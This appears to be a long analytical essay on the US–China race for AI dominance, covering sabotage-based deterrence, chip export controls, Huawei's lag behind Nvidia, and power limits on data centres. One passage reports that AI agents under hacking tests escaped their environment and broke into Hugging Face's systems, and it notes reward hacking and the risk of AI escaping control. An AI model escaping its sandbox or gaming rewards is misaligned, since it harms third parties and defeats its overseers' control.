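Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, make this case in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that a state which sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence will try to sabotage it, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. It concludes that no government can safely make the attempt, because every government knows this. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

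Critics doubt that the threat would work, and Rendall and colleagues collect several of their objections. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that was sure its rival's AI had begun to improve itself might take a similar risk.

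Countries can detect a foreign nuclear test, but they cannot easily tell what an AI model inside a foreign company can do. Karl Mueller, who also writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He adds that covert sabotage is hard to deter with threats of retaliation because it is hard to trace.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, the two countries grow most if both cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such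 as AI that escapes control. These results depend on the payoffs Root assumes. The simplest version is still less comforting than *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to be enough to deter, because in Root's game both countries carry out the sabotage.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make an attack less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The main difficulties they see are that the United States could gain enormously from breaking this promise once it was far ahead, and that a later government might have different goals. Even so, they think partial reassurance could help, because China would not be certain that a decisive advantage was possible or that the United States would use one to crush it.

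The threat of sabotage is too unreliable to rule out a unipolar outcome. It is still dangerous, because a rival could start a war to prevent an advantage that the leading country would never have gained.

### If China were the one ahead

None of the five premises is specific to the United States. Aschenbrenner warned that China could win by building more data centres and stealing American algorithms. He noted that China could already make good enough chips, and that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

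To gain a decisive lead, China would need far more compute, or a new method that requires much less of it. Theft alone would probably not be enough, since a stolen model running on one-seventh of the chips would do less research than the original. Aschenbrenner counters that China might move faster by taking fewer precautions.

China would also have to stop releasing its best models as open-weight, because otherwise American companies could download a breakthrough on the day it came out. It would then have to put the new model to use faster than the United States could catch up. Ding doubts that it would, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. American nuclear weapons would also protect the United States, just as Chinese ones protect China. China could become dominant, but that would require more changes from the present than American dominance would.

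### If no state controls the result

The argument also assumes that a government ends up in charge. Bostrom called a world with a single highest decision-maker a "singleton", and that decision-maker does not have to be a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence, possibly a company or a small group of people, could take over.

A sudden capability lead could also leave the AI dominant, rather than the country that built it. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect AI to escape human control largely agree about how fast AI will develop but disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. So anyone who thinks superintelligence will soon make one country dominant also needs a good reason to think that country can control it.

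A country with a sudden lead in AI cannot safely assume that it would control its own systems. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and the systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not have full control of its own test, though the incident was far less serious than an AI takeover.

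Aschenbrenner and Rendall both think a close race makes this danger worse. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a large lead so that it can slow down at the critical moment, perhaps for six months. But Rendall and colleagues want it to avoid provoking a race, partly because China does not yet seem determined to race. In the worked example, a leader that paused for six months at the threshold would have only three months of its lead left when it restarted. If it feared China too much to pause, it might well reach superintelligence first and lose control of it, as in RAND's scenario The AGI Coup.

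## Chips: tighter controls against a closing gap

A lead in AI lasts longer if the rival cannot get enough compute to catch up. Since 2022 the United States has limited the chips China can buy, while China has tried to make its own. Each time Washington closes off a way to get chips, Chinese companies become more dependent on Chinese chipmakers. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, but Chinese chips are about four years behind, and China makes far fewer of them.

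### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

A chipmaker's total compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. A country with weak chips can compensate by making more of them, but China is behind in both number and performance. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend series, China's best-known alternative.

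| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average performance, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Epoch AI rounds the result to 25. Huawei does not publish its output, so the researchers worked it out from the memory each chip needs. They estimate that Huawei can make 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese factories mass-produce, 430,000 of an older model with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 with advanced Chinese memory, and 80,000 more with newly smuggled memory. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

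The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the figure highly speculative. But that uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, since even at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals, Huawei makes only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

The comparison uses the maximum speed on each chip's specification sheet, but real performance also depends on software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may offer about as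 much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. This helps explain why DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese ones to run their models, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports.

The 25-fold gap between the companies is in chips made in one year, while the sevenfold gap between the countries is in the total AI compute they already have. China's stock includes many Nvidia chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, its share of world compute would probably fall. The company comparison also leaves out other chip designers on both sides, such as Google and Amazon in the United States and Cambricon in China.

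### Lithography, memory and yield

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's newest chips, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times to print fine details. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra step can introduce defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China probably won't have its own EUV machines until after that.

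High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, is an even tighter limit at the moment. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to make it in volume. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of its share in 2026. Huawei has already adapted by selling its current chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions and saving the scarce HBM for the one that needs it most.

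Yield is the proportion of chips that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain at least one. If a die (a single piece of silicon) with area *a* has yield *y*, then at the same density of defects a die with area *A* has yield:

*y*^(*A*/*a*)

Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips work, only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would (0.7^5.84). This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which uses two of about 400 square millimetres. Its previous AI chip used two of about 665. At the same assumed defect rate, the yield per die would rise from 18 to 35 percent.

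These limits make one another worse. A company that cannot pack transistors more densely can still build a more powerful chip by using more silicon, but bigger dies have lower yields. Joining several small dies avoids some of that loss, but a failure during assembly wastes all of them, along with the expensive memory packaged with them.

### What Huawei promises and what Epoch AI expects

Huawei plans to double the computing power of its chips every year and to connect very large numbers of them. Xu (2025), one of the company's leaders, announced the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028 in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Xu also repeated an earlier admission that China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

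In the speech, Xu said that a Huawei machine with 8,192 Ascend chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 system. But it would also have almost 57 times as many processors, so by Huawei's figures each would have about an eighth of the computing power of one of Nvidia's.

In September 2026 Huawei moved its chip schedule forward. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that one version of the Ascend 960 will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and that the 980 will follow in 2029. Huawei also said it had deployed more than 1,000 of its "supernodes", which connect up to 384 of the older 910C chips. If all of them are full, they contain about 384,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. This is an achievement for a company under sanctions, but it is just over 1 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2026. The new supernode for the Ascend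 960 is also smaller than planned, with 4,096 chips instead of 15,488.

Huawei has ample demand for its AI chips. The Financial Times reported that the company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, although Reuters could not verify the figures (Arámburo, 2026, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the HBM version of the Ascend 950, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

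Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve a great deal but not catch up with Nvidia by 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, puts Huawei around four years behind throughout, in both chip performance and total output. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and the gap should reach 17.5 times in 2027. According to TechRepublic's *Huawei Touts ’62 Times Quicker’ AI Chips to Overwhelm Nvidia*, the research firm Bernstein similarly estimated that Huawei's Ascend 950 would have about 6 percent of the power of Nvidia's VR200 superchip.

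As Chinese memory production grows, Huawei's lower computing power per gigabyte of memory becomes a larger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these mean Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei does with Chinese HBM. By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

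Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese companies could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China expands HBM production 18-fold. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, still fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026.

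Huawei's best hope after that is LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of computing circuits to fit in more transistors without better lithography. The company has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

### How long a 25-fold gap takes to close

Suppose Nvidia's yearly output doubles every year and Huawei's triples. Each year the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 3/2, so the number of years *t* until they are equal is:

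*t* = ln 25 / ln 1.5 ≈ 7.9

The gap would close in about eight years, around the end of 2034. That date depends heavily on Huawei's growth rate and the starting gap. The next table keeps Nvidia's output doubling and adds the wider gap of 200, which counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM.

| Huawei's output each year | Years to close a 25-fold gap | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
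| Doubles | Never | Never |
| Grows 2.5 times | 14 | 24 |
| Triples | 8 | 13 |
| Quadruples | 5 | 8 |

Epoch AI expects something close to annual doubling for Nvidia and tripling for Huawei between 2026 and 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But Huawei would then start 200-fold behind Nvidia, so at those rates it would catch up around 2039 instead of 2034.

Neither date is a reliable forecast. After eight years of tripling, Huawei would be making more than 6,500 times as many H100-equivalents as today, and Nvidia about 250 times as many. Such growth is hard to imagine for physical products. The calculation is more useful as a check on claims that China is about to catch up. Doubling its output would be impressive for Huawei, but if Nvidia's output also doubled, Huawei would only have kept pace.

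China may not need to close this gap to remain a second AI power, since its developers have kept up so far with much less compute. No one has a good estimate of how much further their share of compute can fall before they fall behind.

### The controls up to the end of 2025

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It widened the rules over the next two years and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Chinese companies found ways around the rules. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of advanced wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and many of the chips it made in 2025 contained TSMC silicon.

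In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the parameters of some AI models. American companies and allied governments objected. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule but did not say exactly what would replace it.

Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the chip Nvidia was previously allowed to sell, and nine times the limit in the American rules. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so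 that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

### Licensed sales in 2026

In January 2026 the US government began to consider H200 licences case by case. By May it had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers, including some on a Pentagon list of companies that help the Chinese military, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. If most were H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, they would provide nearly a third as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for the year.

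But H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, even though more Chinese companies had licences (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The Chinese government was also holding back imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

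Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about four-fifths of what Huawei was expected to make from AI chips in an average quarter. Less than a month later, Nvidia stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors about the halt and said the company had no current plans to resume. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that she did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

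### Smuggling, rented compute and the November rule

Smuggling brings chips into China that Washington has not licensed. Anthropic cites federal prosecutors' charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. US and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Straits Times describes the flow of Nvidia's most sophisticated chips into China as modest. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of all Chinese compute, unless most of the smuggled chips were older models.

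Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Until recently this was often legal, because the controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Megaspeed provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this on 15 November. It took effect four days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the main changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

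- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
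- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar customer's advanced design is not a restricted AI chip, which should make it harder to order through a shell company.
- The government formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to run a model for many customers or to train a small one, but frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips. The limit also covers linked data centres, so a developer cannot easily avoid it by splitting a training run across connected sites.

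The rule will be hard to enforce because it depends on what suppliers and data centres know about their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users. It also describes Senate bills that would let Congress review chip licences and have the Commerce Department track chips after sale.

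### Chipmaking equipment

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment work more slowly than restrictions on chips, but they matter more in the long run because they determine how many chips China can make for itself. China cannot buy EUV machines, but it still gets some DUV machines, and maintenance and repairs for those it already has. Anthropic wants the US government to close these gaps. One of the Senate bills would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

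The controls leave out much of the equipment needed for LogicFolding. Epoch AI examined each step of the process and found that China can still import most of the machines that align and bond layers of silicon. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned about 27 percent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Controls on these machines would come too late to stop Huawei's first two-layer chips but might delay the more complicated ones it plans for the 2030s.

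### Whether the controls work

Supporters believe the controls keep China far behind. Anthropic says the best evidence comes from Chinese AI companies, whose executives name the shortage of compute as a main obstacle. One executive said that getting restricted American chips could have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic also argues that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing launched its major chip programmes years earlier.

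Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and take customers away from American companies. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia's share of that market collapsed while orders for Huawei's chips surged. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the controls forced the company to build its own supply chain. Huawei's software may also improve. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find and fix their weaknesses, as American developers did for Nvidia's. According to Caijing, 61 percent of the developers working on Huawei's main AI software platform are now from outside the company.

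Companies on both sides of the debate over chip controls have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia profits from every chip it sells in China, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese companies that would use those chips. Huawei benefits if people believe the controls have failed, since Washington might then relax them. Anthropic makes a similar point about Chinese officials who call the controls futile.

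The two claims can also both be true. Controls could make Huawei grow faster and still leave China with much less compute, because the American chips China loses would provide more of it than the extra Chinese chips it gains. So Huawei's rising sales do not show that the controls have failed. The better test is to compare how much compute China has with how much it would have without the controls.

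On that test, the evidence favours the supporters for the next few years. Huawei cannot meet existing demand because it is short of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, so it cannot immediately make more Ascend chips when Nvidia loses a sale. Nvidia's case is also weaker because in 2026, when Washington was willing to allow sales, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect domestic chipmakers. More American licences would therefore not necessarily win back the market. Still, Nvidia had not lost the market completely, since it sold $2.4 billion worth of chips in China in a single quarter once both governments allowed it.

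The critics' case is stronger over a longer period, because higher prices and guaranteed customers give Huawei and CXMT money and reasons to expand, and those investments may take five or ten years to pay off. A government that expects transformative AI by 2028 has good reason to risk strengthening them. But if AI takes decades to transform economies, that government may have helped create a strong competitor in exchange for a fairly brief advantage.

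The small gap between American and Chinese models does not settle the argument either, because Chinese companies also used smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation. The November rule will be a better test because it closes one of these routes.

### A war or blockade over Taiwan

Both countries' plans assume that Taiwan keeps making chips. A war or a blockade would cut off most of Nvidia's supply, because TSMC makes its processors there. TSMC's factories in Arizona would make up some of the loss, but they could not replace Taiwan quickly. The United States would still have the chips already in its data centres, so its lead would shrink over years rather than months. Nvidia's 2026 output alone has as much computing capacity as Huawei would produce in 26 years at its present rate, or in about five years if Huawei's output doubled annually.

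China would suffer too. Every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent depends on TSMC. SMIC could keep working, but it needs foreign machines and spare parts, which the United States and its allies would probably stop supplying in a war. Fighting around Taiwan could also disrupt shipments of South Korean memory. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is more exposed than America's to a semiconductor supply shock.

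So neither side could expect a quick AI victory from a war. Most likely, both would have far fewer new chips, and the existing American advantage would last for some time. But the controls may gradually change China's calculations, because the less China can get from TSMC, the less it would lose if TSMC stopped production. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind might also see some benefit in halting its rival's supply of chips. RAND's scenario Mushroom Cloud Computing begins with a similar fear.

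### Signposts

| Signpost | The gap is holding or growing | The gap is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | CXMT misses the forecast of 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 | CXMT reaches 100,000 a month before the end of 2028 |
| Huawei's next chip | The Ascend 960 arrives late or in small numbers | It ships in volume in early 2027 |
| Training | Leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips | One of them trains a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese chips |
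| Rented compute | Data centres abroad drop their large Chinese customers after February 2027 | Washington grants many licences, or Chinese companies rent through intermediaries |
| American sales | Nvidia's halt continues | Nvidia resumes large shipments with both governments' approval |
| Equipment | The Netherlands and Japan restrict more machines and repairs | China mass-produces chips with its own EUV machines before 2030 |

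Memory production is the most useful signpost until about 2028, because it limits how many advanced chips Huawei can make. After that, the performance of each chip will matter more. Huawei's revenue is a poor guide at any time. The company recently raised the price of the HBM version of the Ascend 950 by 60 percent, which increases revenue without adding compute.

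## Electricity and money: who can build and run the data centres

New chips add to a country's AI power only if it has the electricity to run them and the money to build data centres around them. Analysts often describe the United States as having chips but lacking electricity, and China as the reverse. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* similarly treats hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that the only constraints on the AI race between the two superpowers are financial and physical, because nobody meaningfully regulates it.

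### The lesser of chips and power

A country's usable compute is the lesser of what its installed chips can do and what its available electricity can run:

usable compute = min(*C*, *e* × *P*)

*C* is the capacity of all the installed chips at full speed, *P* is the power available to them, and *e* is how much computing each gigawatt supports, which depends on the chips' efficiency.

Suppose an American site uses 1 gigawatt to run chips equivalent to 1 million H100s. If Chinese chips do a third as much computing per watt, China needs 3 gigawatts to match it. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, so it can supply that easily. Getting enough chips is much harder. Huawei's chips average 0.59 of an H100's computing power in 2026, so matching the American site would take about 1.7 million of them, more than Epoch AI expects the company to make all year.

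The next table uses invented figures to show how much each kind of country would gain from more chips or more power. One unit is the work done by the 1-gigawatt American site.

| | Short of power | Short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips can do | 10 units | 2 units |
| What the electricity can run | 8 units (8 GW) | 10 units (30 GW) |
| Usable compute | 8 units | 2 units |
| Usable compute with 50% more chips | 8 units | 3 units |
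| Usable compute with 50% more power | 10 units | 2 units |

The country short of chips gains nothing from more power plants until it has five times as many chips. After that, its spare electricity becomes very valuable, because it can plug in new chips as fast as it gets them. The Guardian Nigeria's commentary *Energy will decide the AI race* predicts that reliable, affordable electricity will soon be the decisive advantage in AI. That may be true for a country with more chips than it can power, but China is not yet in that position.

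### How much electricity China's new capacity delivers

Comparisons of the two countries usually rely on nameplate capacity, which is the most that power plants can produce at any moment. The newsletter article *Power Divide* puts it at nearly 3,900 gigawatts in China and roughly 1,500 in the United States. It also reports that China added 543 gigawatts in 2025 alone. But solar panels produce nothing at night, and many coal plants run only part of the time. The energy that plants deliver in a year is:

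energy = nameplate capacity × 8,760 hours × average output as a share of the maximum

This share is especially low for much of what China builds. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Energy will win the AI arms race*, 86 percent of China's new capacity in 2024 was renewable, and 74 percent of that was solar. The table below applies rough assumptions about average output to those proportions.

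| New Chinese capacity, 2024 | Nameplate | Assumed average output | Same energy as a plant running nonstop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 273 GW | 15% | 41 GW |
| Wind and other renewables | 96 GW | 25% | 24 GW |
| Coal, gas and nuclear | 60 GW | 50% | 30 GW |
| Total | 429 GW | 22% | 95 GW |

So the headline figure is more than four times the 95 gigawatts that the plants deliver on average. Even so, the 95 gigawatts China added in a single year is more than the projected growth in demand from all the world's data centres between 2025 and 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used 485 TWh in 2025, so the increase would be about 515 TWh a year, or about 59 gigawatts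 running nonstop.

However, most of China's new electricity goes to other users. The country consumes roughly 10,000 TWh a year, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 5.5 percent in 2026, mainly because of factories and electric cars. That growth takes about 63 gigawatts of continuous supply. If China adds as much supply as it did in 2024, about 32 gigawatts are left over. This is much less than the nameplate figures suggest, but enough for ten of the 3-gigawatt sites in the example each year.

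### Why American data centres wait for power

The United States has plenty of fuel and money to build power plants. Its main difficulty is getting electricity to a particular site in time. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American consumption will rise by close to 2 percent a year through 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. The US Energy Information Administration puts consumption at a little over 4,000 TWh, so 2 percent growth would add about 80 TWh a year, or 9 gigawatts of continuous supply. According to Semafor's *global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds*, data centres should account for about half of the growth this decade, which works out to between 4 and 5 gigawatts more each year.

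In Texas and Virginia, the data centres waiting for a grid connection would together need more power than the present peak demand, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Ny prognos*, a Swedish article on the IEA's November outlook. Worldwide, the outlook identifies 93 large "AI factories" that would need around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is about the total capacity of all American data centres at the end of 2025. Developers will never build many of the queued projects, partly because some apply in several places for a single data centre. But a serious project may still have to wait while the grid operator studies the speculative ones ahead of it.

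Besides waiting in the queue, developers need permits, and utilities need transformers and new transmission lines, both of which are slow to arrive. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, which lengthened the wait for them too. Local opposition has also grown as residents worry about electricity prices and the environment. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA in April 2026, describes most of these problems and finds that they make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. The largest technology companies planned to spend 75 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, but the IEA kept its central projection for 2030 close to the previous year's.

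That caution comes from limited chip supply as well as limited electricity. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced chip packaging alongside turbines and grid connections as bottlenecks. The United States has far more chips than China, but its companies would buy even more if they could, so "chips but no power" is too simple a description of its position.

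The Carnegie Endowment calculated in June 2026 that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price. Moderate tariffs on chip servers would cost only about a third as much as the delay. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so a developer gains little from cheap power if the data centre opens late. The delay would also drop the United States to fifth in Carnegie's ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

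### The remedies under way

Some American developers avoid the queue by building their own gas plants next to the data centre. Using satellite images, the IEA found that work has started on about a fifth of these projects, which may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a data centre with its own plant has no grid to rely on when a turbine fails or its chips suddenly need more power. The IEA estimates that a 1-gigawatt site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating capacity. Turbines are also scarce, so building a plant may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection.

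Using the existing grid better may be quicker. Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours, or to run on batteries, can connect before the utility builds new lines. Developers could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries in data centres worldwide by 2030. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to grids worldwide, and that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. Both totals include power plants and storage as well as data centres, so they do not show how much computing the United States could add.

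The Trump administration has also pushed to keep old coal plants open. This helps in the short term because the plants already have grid connections, but it adds no new capacity.

China is one of the few producers of critical inputs for the power electronics in new data centres, and the IEA notes that trade restrictions have already affected some minerals and battery components. China could therefore slow American data-centre construction by restricting these exports, much as the United States slows China's by withholding chips.

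### What a solved American grid would look like

The grid would no longer hold back American AI if every new chip could start work in the year it arrived. Suppose the United States receives 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same as its share of world AI compute. Those chips would be equivalent to nearly 17 million H100s and would need about 17 gigawatts at the efficiency assumed for the 1-gigawatt site, or about 8 if they do twice as much work per watt. The forecasts above have American data centres adding 4 to 5 gigawatts a year, so the grid would have to supply roughly two to four times as much new power as analysts now expect.

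This is a rough estimate. Some new chips replace old ones, which frees power, and few data centres use their full capacity all the time. But the estimate leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

A 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy gives a similar range. It estimates that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and projects that they will use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, an average increase of about 30 to 80 TWh a year. Half of the IEA's forecast growth is about 40 TWh a year, near the bottom of that range. If the grid were no longer a constraint, it would supply data centres with the full 80 TWh of extra electricity each year, equivalent to adding about 9 gigawatts of continuous supply annually, and would connect a site within the two years or so that it takes to build one.

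OpenAI has asked for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. Even if each year's new plants produced only a third of their maximum on average, they would supply 33 gigawatts, several times what data centres would need under the highest official projection.

### China's spare power and empty data centres

Chinese planners have built more generating capacity than the country normally uses, and many coal plants could run for longer. China can therefore supply a large new site quickly without waiting for a new power plant, which the United States cannot do. The IEA expects coal to provide nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres by 2030, while natural gas provides around 60 percent for large American ones, according to Kitson.

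Much of China's cheap power is in the north and west, which have the best sites for wind and solar, but most of its technology companies and their customers are near the east coast. In 2022 the government launched a programme called "East Data, West Computing" to build data centres inland and connect them to eastern cities. Inland sites suit training, which can happen anywhere with power and chips. They are less suitable for applications that need instant answers, because data takes longer to travel to and from users on the coast.

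The programme encouraged local governments to build before they had customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese publications, that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity stood unused. Investors with little experience of AI had rushed in, and many had built remote data centres for training just as demand shifted towards running models. Despite this unused capacity, Huawei could not meet demand for its chips in 2026, so China seems to have had too many data centres that developers did not want and too few good chips. In the formula, *C* should include only chips that somebody can use.

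Subsidies partly offset another weakness of Chinese chips, their higher electricity use. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. If those chips need three times as much electricity for the same work, a data centre paying half price would still have a bill one and a half times that of one running American chips at full price. The subsidy makes Huawei's chips more attractive to buyers, but it doesn't ease the memory shortage that limits how many Huawei can make.

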